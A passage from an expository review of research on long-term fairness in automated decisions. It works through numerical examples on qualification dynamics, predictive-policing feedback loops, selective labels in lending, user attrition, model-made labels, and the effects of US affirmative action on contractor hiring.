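In Mouzannar and colleagues' model, a given admissions outcome has the same effect on the next cohort in both groups. Real groups may respond differently, as men and women did in Carlana and colleagues' study of college places in Chile. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, let each group respond in its own way. When the groups differ only in their responses, equal selection rates narrow the outcome gap if acceptance helps people qualify and widen it if acceptance leads them to make less effort.

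### Four chances for each group

In the model, a person is either qualified or unqualified, and the institution can't see which. It sees features such as a credit score and accepts everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. A person's probability of being qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they are qualified now, and the decision. Each group therefore has four such probabilities, as in this invented example.

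| Present state and decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, rejected | 20% | 10% |
| Unqualified, accepted | 40% | 30% |
| Qualified, rejected | 60% | 50% |
| Qualified, accepted | 80% | 70% |

Acceptance raises every chance here, perhaps because a job comes with training. Zhang and colleagues call this the "leg-up" effect. In the opposite effect, "lack of motivation", acceptance lowers people's chances because they see less reason to make an effort. Both effects can occur at once, and the four numbers show only the net result. They also reflect anything else that might matter, such as how hard it is for people to make an effort and how much support they get from their community.

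In the example, acceptance adds 20 points to anyone's chance. If π is a group's qualification rate and *s* its selection rate, then

next π in A = 0.2 + 0.4π + 0.2*s* and next π in B = 0.1 + 0.4π + 0.2*s*.

In the long run, A's rate settles at 1/3 + *s*/3 and B's at 1/6 + *s*/3. The outcome gap is therefore

1/6 + (selection rate in A − selection rate in B)/3.

The first term, 16.7 points, comes from the groups' different responses. Equalizing selection rates removes the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If acceptance subtracts 20 points instead of adding them, the second term changes sign, so A's higher selection rate reduces the gap.

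Suppose the features identify qualified people perfectly, so an unconstrained institution accepts exactly those people. For the lack-of-motivation case, the table swaps the chances of accepted and rejected people.

| Effect of acceptance | Policy | A qualified | B qualified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | Unconstrained | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Leg-up | Equal rates at 25% | 41.7% | 25% | 16.7 points |
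| Leg-up | Equal rates at 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| Lack of motivation | Unconstrained | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| Lack of motivation | Equal rates at 37.5% | 54.2% | 37.5% | 16.7 points |
| Lack of motivation | Equal rates at 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points |

Theorem 4 in the paper covers the realistic case in which features indicate only imperfectly who is qualified. It assumes that equally qualified people have the same distribution of features in both groups. Equal selection rates then narrow the gap under the leg-up effect and widen it under lack of motivation, and the group that was behind stays behind. When the gap narrows, B usually ends higher and A lower than they would without the constraint.

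Zhang and colleagues also calculated the gap for nine randomly drawn sets of chances under each effect. Under the leg-up effect, equal selection rates cut the largest gap from 61 points to 36, but the median reduction was 1.5 points. Under the lack-of-motivation effect, equal selection rates widened the gap by a median of 5.8 points. In all eighteen cases, equality of opportunity moved the gap in the same direction as equal selection rates did, but by less.

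The theorem has two limits that matter for the feedback argument. It requires the population to have only one equilibrium, and Zhang and colleagues can guarantee this when acceptance and rejection have nearly the same effect. The guarantee therefore covers the situations in which a selection rule has the least power to move the gap. (There may be a single equilibrium in other situations too.)

The theorem also requires acceptance to affect qualified and unqualified people in the same direction. Liu and colleagues' lending model does not meet this condition, because a loan helps borrowers who repay and harms those who default. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues found no general ranking of the policies, and small changes in the numbers can reverse the result.

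### When the same features mean different things

Groups can also differ in how well their features reflect their qualifications. For instance, unqualified applicants from B might score lower on an admissions test than unqualified applicants from A, while qualified applicants from both groups score alike.

Theorem 5 covers this case when responses are identical, there is a leg-up effect, and the institution gains enough from good decisions to be fairly lenient. Without a constraint, B ends up behind because the institution can recognise B's unqualified applicants more easily. It therefore rejects more of them, and they miss the help acceptance would have given them. Equality of opportunity always narrows this gap without reversing it, while equal selection rates may narrow it or put A behind instead.

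In the update equation, which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether acceptance helps qualified or unqualified people more. Suppose that half of each group is qualified and the institution accepts 50 of every 100 people in each group. In A it accepts 40 qualified people and 10 unqualified ones. In B, where the test separates them better, it accepts 45 and 5. If acceptance adds 30 percentage points to a qualified person's chance and 10 to an unqualified person's, it produces 13 additional qualified people in A and 14 in B, so B moves ahead. If we swap the two benefits, the numbers are 7 and 6, and A moves ahead. If both benefits are 20 percentage points, the groups gain equally.

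The reversals in the paper's examples look harmless. Equal selection rates reversed the order of the groups in five of nine random draws, and the largest reversed gap was 0.06 percentage points. In the other four draws, gaps that had been as large as 26 points shrank to less than 0.2 points. Equality of opportunity left gaps of up to 17 points. These results are among the most favourable to independence in any of the models, and they depend on the groups responding alike.

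Theorem 3 looks worse for independence. It shows that when groups with different features would become equally qualified without a constraint, requiring equal selection rates leaves them unequally qualified. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a constraint will often do harm in such cases. But groups with different features usually end up equal only if their responses also differ and the two differences cancel out. The theorem is a good reason not to impose equal rates on groups that are already converging, though it has little bearing on groups with a lasting gap.

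### An equality that no cut-off can reach

Equal outcomes may require unequal selection rates. In the first example, the groups become equally qualified only if the institution's selection rate is 50 percentage points higher in B than in A. For instance, if it accepted 25% of A and 75% of B, both groups would settle at 41.7% qualified.

Sometimes even that is impossible. If an institution rejects everyone in a group, or accepts everyone, the group's long-run qualification rate is

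chance of becoming qualified / (chance of becoming qualified + chance of ceasing to be qualified).

Group A has the same numbers as in the first example. If the institution rejects everyone in A, the rate settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. If it accepts everyone, the rate settles at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. Every other cut-off gives a rate in between.

Suppose people in B have much less chance of improving. An unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified is 5% after a rejection and 10% after an acceptance, and a qualified person's chance of staying qualified is 50% after a rejection and 60% after an acceptance. The lowest qualification rate B can reach is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9%, and the highest is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%.

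The two ranges don't overlap, so no pair of cut-offs can make the groups equal. Even if the institution accepted everyone in B and nobody in A, a gap of 13 points would remain. Equal selection rates leave a larger gap, 24 points if the institution rejects everyone and 47 if it accepts everyone.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule. If the ranges overlap, separate cut-offs can bring both groups to any rate that lies in both ranges. If they don't overlap, no cut-offs can. (The interval printed in their proposition is for the ratio of unqualified to qualified people, although the wording suggests that it is for the qualification rate itself.)

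The remaining option is to change how people fare after the decision. If extra training doubled the chance that an accepted but unqualified person in B becomes qualified, from 10% to 20%, the top of B's range would rise to 33% and equal the bottom of A's. Equality would still require accepting all of B and none of A. If the training also raised the share of B's qualified recruits who stay qualified from 60% to 80%, B could reach 50%, and less extreme policies could make the groups equal. Raising any of the four chances raises the group's long-run rate, so support for rejected applicants also helps.

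An institution that has to keep selection rates equal can still raise the qualification rates of both groups by changing the common rate. Under a leg-up effect, this takes a more lenient policy than the one that is most profitable in the short run, and under lack of motivation it takes a stricter one. Zhang and colleagues show that the institution can also earn more in the long run this way.

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) also allows responses to differ by group and proposes that decisions give every group the same average expected gain in qualification. This would stop selection from widening any gap between groups, but it wouldn't close an existing one.

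### Simulations with real data and assumed responses

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to the FICO credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used. Black borrowers made up 12% of the simulated population and had an initial repayment rate of 34%, while white borrowers made up 88% and had an initial rate of 76%. The scores and initial rates came from data, but the four chances that determine everything that happens afterwards did not.

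In every credit simulation, Zhang and colleagues assumed a leg-up effect. When they gave both groups the same chances of becoming or staying creditworthy, equal selection rates generally brought the groups' repayment rates together. Equality of opportunity did so only if good borrowers had a high enough chance of staying creditworthy after a refusal, and could otherwise widen the gap. When they gave Black borrowers lower chances, the gap in repayment grew.

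Equal selection rates do better here than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, mainly because a loan in these simulations never reduces anyone's chance of repaying the next one, even if they default.

Some of the tested chances were also extreme. At one end of the range, a person unable to repay had a 90% chance of being able to repay in the next round if they got a loan, while a person able to repay had only a 10% chance of remaining so if they were refused one.

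Zhang and colleagues support the leg-up assumption by citing research on group lending in Burkina Faso, where training and good leadership within groups of borrowers improved repayment. This research is stronger evidence that training borrowers improves repayment than that a loan alone makes people more reliable.

A second set of simulations used records of 5,278 US defendants from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. In these simulations, the "qualified" people are those who reoffend, and "acceptance" means prison. The initial reoffending rates were 52.3% among Black defendants and 39.1% among white defendants. The simulations tested whether these rates stabilize at all when there is no fairness constraint and both groups respond to decisions in the same way.

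Zhang and colleagues tested 125 sets of reoffending probabilities in which prison made people less likely to reoffend, and the reoffending rate oscillated in 29% of them. This happens, in a simplified case, when a court imprisons everyone if it expects more than half to reoffend, and nobody otherwise. If 30% reoffend after prison and 60% after release, the court will alternate between the two policies forever. A stricter cut-off, which sent more people to prison, raised the share of oscillating cases to 36%, and a more lenient one lowered it to 12%. When prison made people more likely to reoffend, the rate never oscillated.

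Nobody has measured the four chances. Zhang and colleagues say that these chances may be extremely hard to measure, and that small changes in them can sometimes reverse the conclusions. To use Theorem 4, a regulator would need to know at least whether acceptance helps or discourages people, and whether it has the same effect on qualified and unqualified people.

### Gaps that last although the groups are alike

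If both groups have the same features and responses in Zhang and colleagues' model, and there is only one equilibrium, any starting gap between them fades over time. In *Unintended Selection*, Raab and Liu (2021) try to explain lasting gaps without assuming that the groups are inherently different. The groups in their model differ only in size and in how many members are qualified at the start, but the gap can last forever under a rule that ignores group membership.

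People in this model decide whether to become qualified by imitating others, favouring strategies that are common and seem successful. The groups are isolated, so people imitate only members of their own group. Someone whose friend built up a credit history, got a loan and opened a shop may do the same, while someone whose neighbours got loans without that preparation may not bother.

Imitation changes a group's odds, meaning the number of qualified people for each unqualified person:

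next odds = present odds × (success of qualified people / success of unqualified people).

Under a group-blind rule, qualified people have the same average outcome in both groups, and unqualified people also have the same average outcome in both groups. The odds of being qualified therefore change by the same factor in both groups each round. If 60% of A and 40% of B are qualified, A's odds are 2.25 times B's and stay so in every later round. The gap in qualification rates can disappear only if everyone in both groups eventually becomes qualified, or nobody does.

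Qualification rates stop changing when qualified and unqualified people do equally well, and whether they do depends on the average rate across the whole population. In Raab and Liu's main simulation, which has two groups of equal size, change stops when that average is about 43%. Groups that start at 60% and 40% would settle at 52.7% and 33.1%, so both rates fall but the gap between them barely narrows. The group-blind rule satisfies equalised odds throughout.

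Raab and Liu compared several rules for intervening. The table shows one round calculated under three of them, starting from that settled state and using the settings of their main simulation.

| Rule | A qualified after one round | B qualified after one round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 52.7% | 33.1% | 19.6 points |
| Equal selection rates | 60.5% | 26.0% | 34.5 points |
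| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 46.8% | 39.3% | 7.5 points |

Equal selection rates make the gap much wider. The lender has to lower B's cut-off and raise A's, so the share of unqualified people who get loans rises from 15% to 23% in B and falls from 15% to 10% in A. This makes being unqualified more attractive in B and less attractive in A. In the full simulation, the population ends in a patronizing equilibrium, as it can in Coate and Loury's model.

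This result depends heavily on the payoffs. Raab and Liu assign a payoff of 5.5 to an unqualified person who gets a loan and 1 to a qualified person who gets one, so people do best by borrowing without being able to repay. If only qualified people gained from a loan, lowering B's cut-off would encourage people in B to qualify. The simulation shows that equal selection rates can fail between otherwise identical groups, but it uses payoffs that strongly favour that failure.

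Choosing the most profitable cut-off for each group separately closes the gap in this setting, because the cut-off for B is stricter and makes borrowing without preparation less rewarding for its members. This policy violates both independence and equalised odds. B, the less qualified group, catches up by receiving fewer loans in the meantime, which is the reverse of the mechanism in the feedback argument.

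Raab and Liu's own proposal, feedback control, makes small adjustments to the cut-offs in proportion to the current gap. In the main simulation it too is stricter towards the less qualified group, but it closes the gap permanently, because once the groups are equal they stay equal under a group-blind rule. Raab and Liu suggest loosening the cut-off for everyone at the same time, so that no applicant loses a loan because of the adjustment.

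A small subsidy that loosens the cut-off equally for all groups has no lasting effect, because the population drifts back when the subsidy ends. Raab and Liu leave open whether a large subsidy would work, but the constant ratio of odds suggests that it wouldn't, unless the population settled at a different average afterwards.

They are least confident in the assumption that the groups are completely isolated. They expect that even fairly weak exchange between groups would eventually close the gap under the ordinary group-blind rule. They also warn that the barriers that keep people from learning from one another may not follow race or sex, so the model may fit remote communities better than the groups that discrimination law protects.

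Even when everyone responds to a decision by the same rule, the gap between people can also widen if the benefit depends on how well off they already are. *Tier Balancing* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each person a hidden socio-economic "tier" between 0 and 1, which is also their chance of repaying a loan. Approval and repayment each raise the tier by a percentage, while refusal and default each lower it by the same percentage.

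Suppose the percentage is 10% for both, everyone in A has a tier of 0.6, and everyone in B has a tier of 0.4. If the lender predicts perfectly and lends to exactly the people who would repay, the average tier moves to 0.624 in A and 0.384 in B, and the gap grows from 20 points to 24. If the lender instead approves a random half of each group, the averages become 0.612 and 0.392, so the gap still grows, but only to 22 points.

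Tang and colleagues prove, under further assumptions about how tiers are distributed, that perfect prediction widens the gap in this model. They also show that generally no policy can equalise the groups in one round of decisions. In a simulation on FICO scores, they used counterfactually fair decisions, which would be the same if the person had belonged to another group. The gap shrank until about the twelfth round and then grew again, so a ten-round trial would have missed the reversal.

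## Policing and lending records: when decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

Most of the models so far track how many people in each group are truly qualified. A real bank or police force sees only its own records, and its decisions affect what those records contain. The recorded gap between two groups can therefore shrink or grow even when the people in both groups haven't changed.

### How patrols create a gap between identical districts

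Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as draws from an urn. In the model, a town has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

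Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first recorded crime is in A, A has two of the three balls and gets two-thirds of the patrols, so the next recorded crime is twice as likely to come from A as from B. By the time the urn holds ten balls, every split from 9–1 to 1–9 is equally likely, so the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8–2 is 44%. As more crimes are recorded, the split settles at a random level rather than evening out, and half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the records.

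A longer history reduces the role of chance, but it preserves the effects of old patrols. If the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B, A's long-run share averages 60% and falls between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases, so the officer never learns that the districts are the same.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give B only 52% of them. The shift to B can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records, B will typically have only about 61% of the total by the time A has 10,000.

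Larger differences between districts take effect sooner, especially if the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed about 1% of the records each round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district alone, although it had 57% of the two districts' drug crime.

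Reports from residents limit the problem because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, only 3 percentage points too many. Ensign and colleagues warn that real crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, so their methods might not recover the true rates.

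### Correcting the records, or patrolling equally

Their correction discards more records from the district that gets more patrols. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other colour. If A gets 90% of patrols, the officer throws away 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With the same crime rate λ in both districts, the average number of balls added per day is

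0.9 × λ × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × λ × 0.9 for B.

These are equal, so the urn moves back towards an even split. When crime rates differ, the balls settle in proportion to the rates. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to its district's share of patrols works in much the same way, without discarding data. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, and its predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio but were still very noisy.

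Equal patrol rates would also break the loop, because the records would no longer determine where the officer goes. The table shows, for two invented towns, the average number of crimes an officer would record in 1,000 patrols before and after this change.

| Chance of finding a crime, A and B | Patrols before, A and B | Crimes recorded before | Crimes recorded under equal patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
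| 10%, 10% | 800, 200 | 80, 20 | 50, 50 |
| 10%, 15% | 600, 400 | 60, 60 | 50, 75 |

Crime stays the same in both towns, but the recorded gap disappears in the first and appears in the second, so neither change shows whether the true gap has moved. Once patrols are equal, the two districts' records are comparable, provided officers notice the same share of crime in each. Only a later change in the recorded gap, with patrols still equal, would be evidence of a change in crime.

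### Borrowers can look equal when applicants aren't

Selective labels create a similar problem for lenders, who see repayment outcomes only for the applicants they approve. Suppose again that 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay, and that the bank ranks applicants reasonably well by how likely they are to repay.

| Policy | Loans to A, and share repaid | Loans to B, and share repaid | Gap among borrowers | True gap |
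|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50, 90% | 20, 90% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Equal selection rates | 40, 95% | 40, 80% | 15 points | 20 points |

If the bank looked only at its borrowers, it would think that the groups were equal before it adopted equal selection rates and that the rule made group B worse. If it later dropped the rule, the gap would seem to close.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a gap of zero among accepted applicants doesn't guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. Measuring equality of opportunity only on accepted applicants is uninformative, because the measure compares between groups how often the bank accepted people who would repay, and that rate is always 100% among people it accepted.

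The bank could instead use a predictor to guess the missing labels. Valdrighi and colleagues show that it would then measure

true gap + (refusal rate in A × error in A) − (refusal rate in B × error in B),

where "error" is the average amount by which the predictor overestimates repayment among refused applicants. In the example, the unconstrained bank refuses 80 people in B, of whom 22 would repay. If the predictor guesses that 42 of them would, its error is 25 percentage points. Group B then appears to have a base rate of 60%, and the measured gap is zero if the guesses for A are right.

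Even an error that is the same for both groups distorts the gap if the bank refuses more people from one of them. If the predictor overestimates repayment by 10 points in both groups, the unconstrained bank measures a gap of 17 points instead of 20. Under equal selection rates the two errors cancel, and it measures 20. This is a modest advantage of independence, although errors that differ between groups still don't cancel. (Valdrighi and colleagues don't study independence itself, because a bank can check its selection rates without knowing any outcomes.)

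If the bank trains its policy to reduce the measured gap, the policy can do so by changing which applicants get guessed labels, even if no one becomes more likely to repay.

### Accepting some people in order to learn

To prevent this, Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method, SELLF, which limits both the measured gap and the possible error in the guesses. SELLF estimates the error from people the institution accepted at some point, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. If a type of applicant is five times as common among the refused as among the accepted, each accepted applicant of that type counts five times.

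This works only if every type of applicant has had some chance of being accepted. SELLF therefore makes decisions partly at random and penalises policies that separate accepted and refused applicants too sharply. A bank using it would make some loans that look unprofitable, partly for the information they provide.

In a lending simulation based on FICO scores, the method was used to pursue equality of opportunity, meaning equal acceptance rates across groups among people who would repay. The average difference in these rates was 3 percentage points, compared with 30 to 41 points for methods that maximised profit or measured fairness only on accepted applicants. However, the method earned less, with a reward of 1,246 from a starting value of 1,000, while the bank that only maximised profit reached 1,625.

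Only one of the three simulations aimed to reduce the outcome gap itself. It used starting data from Brazil's national school exam, and an institution chose students for an exam preparation programme. Selection raised a student's chance of passing the next exam. The average gap in qualification was 12 points under SELLF, 14 under a more cautious version that always refused applicants it rated as very weak, and 15 under a policy that ignored fairness. A method given every student's true result also left a gap of 12 points, and no method reached the target of 5. SELLF solved most of the measurement problem here, but selection affected exam results much less than students' starting points did.

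Selective labels can mislead a bank even if its decisions have no effect on people. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay, but only 10% have a feature that the bank happens to favour. The bank lends only to those 10%, so it never learns that the others would have repaid. When it retrains its model on the loans it made, the model puts as much weight on the feature as it can, although it would put none on it if trained on outcomes for all applicants.

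In the same paper, Valdrighi and colleagues tested a safer way to retrain, in simulated lending with a penalty on unequal selection rates. For each refused applicant, the bank assumes the worst repayment probability that is plausible given similar borrowers. Over 400 rounds of retraining, this came close to the results of a bank that could see repayment outcomes for all applicants, while retraining on borrowers alone did worse. But the bank must know how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, and it can't learn this if it accepts applicants by a strict cut-off. In an additional test, the researchers estimated this difference from a small group of randomly accepted applicants.

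### When people leave

The groups in the records also change when people stop applying. In the model from Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, each group's pool changes as follows:

next pool = present pool × share who stay + new arrivals.

If 100 new people from each group arrive every round, and 80% of group A but only 50% of group B stay, the pools settle at 500 people for A and 200 for B.

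Zhang and colleagues studied institutions that minimise their total errors when those errors cause people to leave. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, a group that begins to lose its share of the pool keeps losing it, because errors about its members count for less in the total as the group shrinks. Neither equal selection rates nor equality of opportunity prevents this. In their simulations, one group could dominate even when the other had more new arrivals. Requiring equal overall error rates kept the groups' shares in line with arrivals, because errors were what made people leave. By the same logic, equal selection rates would keep the shares stable if people left only because of refusals.

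Departures can also change the apparent outcome gap without changing anyone's ability to repay. Suppose 60% of group A's pool would repay, compared with 40 of the 100 people in group B's. If half of those in B who would default stop applying, 40 of the remaining 70 would repay, or 57%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 3. If instead half of those in B who would repay go to another lender, 20 of the remaining 80 would repay, or 25%, and the gap grows to 35 points.

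Sometimes nearly everyone in a group stops using a system. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of a classifier that was at first equally accurate for two groups of equal size. Users left in proportion to its errors, and the classifier was retrained on those who remained. One group ended up with slightly fewer users by chance, retraining then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared from the data. By then, the average error gave almost no information about how the system treated that group.

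Hashimoto and colleagues prevented the collapse by training on the cases with the largest errors, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. They also asked people to type tweets with an autocomplete tool and say whether they would keep using it. Among those typing tweets in African-American English, the method raised the share who would keep using the tool from 70% to 85% in the simulated long run. They consider the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, where the people with the largest errors may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

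### When decisions become the labels

The recorded gap can close in one round if an institution treats its own decisions as outcomes. Suppose a bank selects 50% of each group and labels everyone it selected "creditworthy" and everyone else "not creditworthy". The next training set then has a base rate of 50% in both groups, regardless of how many people in each would actually repay. A new predictor can match those labels perfectly while satisfying independence, so independence would no longer appear to reduce accuracy.

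In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image classifiers, each on labels made by the one before. In one test, the classifiers judged whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the researchers coloured the digits to create two artificial groups. Scored against its predecessor's labels, each classifier was nearly 100% accurate and had almost the same error rates for both groups. But accuracy against the original labels fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and the differences in selection rates and error rates between the groups grew.

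They then tried to correct this by balancing the training data, so that each batch contained similar numbers from every combination of group and label. The difference in selection rates kept falling, but from about the 15th generation the difference in error rates, measured against the original labels, increased. No policy can change which digit a picture shows, so only the labels could have changed here. Wyllie and colleagues point out that this increase isn't necessarily a fault when the original labels are discriminatory.

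The speed at which model-made labels distort a gap depends on how the model produces them. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that bias amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B repaid in the training data, and the model's only input is an applicant's group. If it labels 60% of A and 40% of B as likely to repay, it reproduces the original 20-point gap. If it gives everyone the most likely label for their group, it labels all of A and none of B as likely to repay, and the gap grows to 100 points.

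The usual quality checks may not reveal the distortion. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text. Differences between demographic groups grew even as the models got better at predicting text.

### Measuring real convergence

The most direct test is to lend to a random sample from each group every year, regardless of score, and record how many repay. With 2,000 such loans per group, the margin of error on how much the repayment gap changed between two years would be about 4 points, enough to detect a fall from 20 points to 15. With 200 loans per group, it would be about 14 points. The test is expensive because 60% of the sample in group B would default, and a default may harm the borrower as well as the bank. Giving only applicants near the cut-off a known chance of acceptance would cost less, but it would measure the gap only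 near the cut-off.

Sometimes an outside source records outcomes for everyone. The Oakland simulations used public health data instead of arrests to measure drug use, and a college could use an exam that rejected applicants also take. The source has to measure both groups the same way, and its definition of success has to stay the same from year to year.

The lender also needs to follow everyone who applied in a given year, including those it refused and those who never applied again. Otherwise it can't tell whether a group's base rate of repayment rose because people became better able to repay or because weaker applicants stopped applying. Counting how many people in each group start and stop applying would at least show when the second explanation is likely.

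Wyllie and colleagues scored every new model on an old test set with its original labels. This method shows whether model-made labels have drifted, but not whether people have improved, because the people in the test set never change. To measure improvement, the bank needs new outcomes that don't depend on its decisions.

Even if the true gap falls, better schools or a stronger economy might be the reason. To attribute the fall to equal selection rates, researchers would need the same measurements from similar institutions that kept their old rules.

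## US employers and universities: what happened when selection rules changed

Nobody has yet compared what happened to people at institutions that built equal selection rates into a predictor with what happened to people at similar institutions that didn't. US law has made a comparison like this possible for human decision-makers, because rules on hiring and admissions covered some employers and universities but not others, and started and stopped at different times. The records mainly show who got the jobs and places, with much less on how those people did afterwards.

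### Federal contractors before and after regulation

From 1965, Executive Order 11246 required firms with sizeable federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities at least in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms with 50 or more employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 had to write yearly plans with numerical goals. The Department of Labor estimated that such firms employed about a quarter of the US workforce. Enforcement was fairly light. The government reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004 and had barred only 43 companies from federal contracts by 2001.

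Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used the fact that firms often win and lose contracts, mostly for reasons unrelated to the race of their employees. His event study lines up workplaces by the number of years before or after an event, such as their first contract, and follows the Black share of employees through those years. He uses workplaces that never had a contract to estimate what would have happened without the rule. If future contractors had already been hiring more Black workers before their first contract, the rule could not explain that trend.

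They hadn't been. The table gives the estimates for Miller's main sample, which covers 36,030 contractor workplaces between 1978 and 2004.

| Period | Change in Black share of employees per year, relative to workplaces that never had a contract |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | −0.01 points |
| After the first contract | +0.18 points |
| Before losing the last contract | +0.32 points |
| After losing the last contract | +0.17 points |

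On average, the Black share rose by 0.8 percentage points, from about 14%, in the five years after a workplace first came under the rule. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the rule stopped applying.

Miller describes growth after deregulation as similar in pace to before. That is true compared with growth after the first contract, but it was only about half as fast as in the last years under regulation. One likely reason the two comparisons differ is that only about 35% of the workplaces were still contractors a year after starting, so the second row of the table mixes regulated and unregulated years. The faster growth under regulation suggests the rule had some additional effect while it was in force. However, growth didn't slow after deregulation in a smaller set of workplaces that Miller could follow for the whole period.

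Miller found little sign that firms kept hiring more Black workers because they hoped to win another contract. After four years without a contract, only about 8% of former contractors got one in the following year, yet the Black share was still rising. It also rose just as fast at workplaces that never won another contract as at those that did.

Miller notes that an increase of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points in the Black share of the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans. His estimate doesn't imply that the rule could have done this. If a contractor hires a Black worker who would otherwise have worked for a firm without a contract, the difference between the two firms grows, but the number of Black people in work stays the same.

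### Why the share kept growing

Part of the continued growth could come from gradual staff turnover. Suppose a firm's workforce is 14% Black and it replaces a tenth of its employees each year. If 16% of its new hires are Black, the share of the workforce rises by 0.8 points in five years and by another 0.5 points in the next five, even though hiring changed only once. Miller raises this possibility but has no data on who joined and left. Turnover also would not explain why the firm in this example doesn't return to its old hiring when the rule ends.

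Miller explains this by arguing that the rule led employers to get better at judging applicants. In his model, an employer finds it harder to recognise good candidates from the minority, perhaps because it relies on recommendations from its mostly white staff. The rule then requires it to hire at equal rates from both groups. Suppose a new job test would raise the share of minority hires who do well from 40% to 70%. An employer that hires two people from the minority would gain an average of 0.6 good workers from the test, while one that has to hire ten would gain three. Requiring equal rates can therefore make the test worth paying for. Once the employer has developed the test, trained its recruiters or built up contacts with new schools, it has little reason to stop using them when the rule lapses.

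Some evidence fits this account. Miller cites a survey in which regulated employers used more screening methods than similar unregulated employers. Larger employers also screen more, and he found that the Black share of a workplace tends to rise as the workplace grows. Among businesses run by Black people, the Black share is lower in larger firms, which fits the idea that better screening helps whichever group the employer knows less well. Miller regards these patterns as only suggestive, because Black employees may have recommended Black friends, or managers may have lost a prejudice after working with more Black colleagues.

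The screening explanation is encouraging for the feedback argument, though the mechanism is unexpected. The employer gets better at recognising good workers, while the workers themselves need not change. Miller's results do not test Coate and Loury's theory of incentives, because one firm's hiring should hardly affect whether people train.

### The dispute over the comparison group

*The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus, 2015) studied the same rule with records from more than 100,000 firms between 1973 and 2003, and found a much smaller effect. Becoming a contractor raised the share of Black women in a firm by 0.041 percentage points and the share of Black men by 0.040 points. The increase for Black women was no longer statistically significant from the fourth year after a firm gained a contract.

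Kurtulus and Miller differ mainly in what they compare. Kurtulus compares firms that hold contracts with firms that don't, including the same firms at times when they had no contract. Miller objects that some of the firms without contracts used to have them. If the rule permanently changed those firms' hiring, its effect appears in both groups and partly cancels out.

A hypothetical firm shows how much this can matter. Its workforce is 14% Black for five years. It then wins a five-year contract, and the Black share rises by 0.16 percentage points a year during the contract and for five years afterward. Nothing changes at other firms.

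| Period | Average Black share |
|---|---|
| Five years before the contract | 14.00% |
| Five years under the contract | 14.48% |
| Five years after the contract | 15.28% |
| All ten years without a contract | 14.64% |

The rule raised the Black share by an average of 0.48 points during the contract and by more afterwards. Comparing the contract years with all the other years wrongly suggests a fall of 0.16 points, because the other years include those after the contract, when the effect was larger.

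Kurtulus finds that in the two periods after a firm lost its contract, the share of Black men didn't fall and the share of Black women kept rising. Miller also finds that the gains lasted, which is a reason to prefer his comparison, because unlike Kurtulus's it allows for lasting gains. They still disagree about timing. Kurtulus finds that contractors' lead in employing Black women grew until the early 1980s and then shrank as the Reagan administration cut enforcement, while Miller finds substantial effects after the cuts as well. The growing number of former contractors in the comparison group could account for some of the decline Kurtulus finds, but neither study shows how much.

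### Police forces under court orders

The contractor rule only required an effort, but US courts ordered some police forces that had lost discrimination cases to hire and promote by race. Alabama's Department of Public Safety had to hire or promote one Black officer for every white one until the upper ranks were at least 25% Black.

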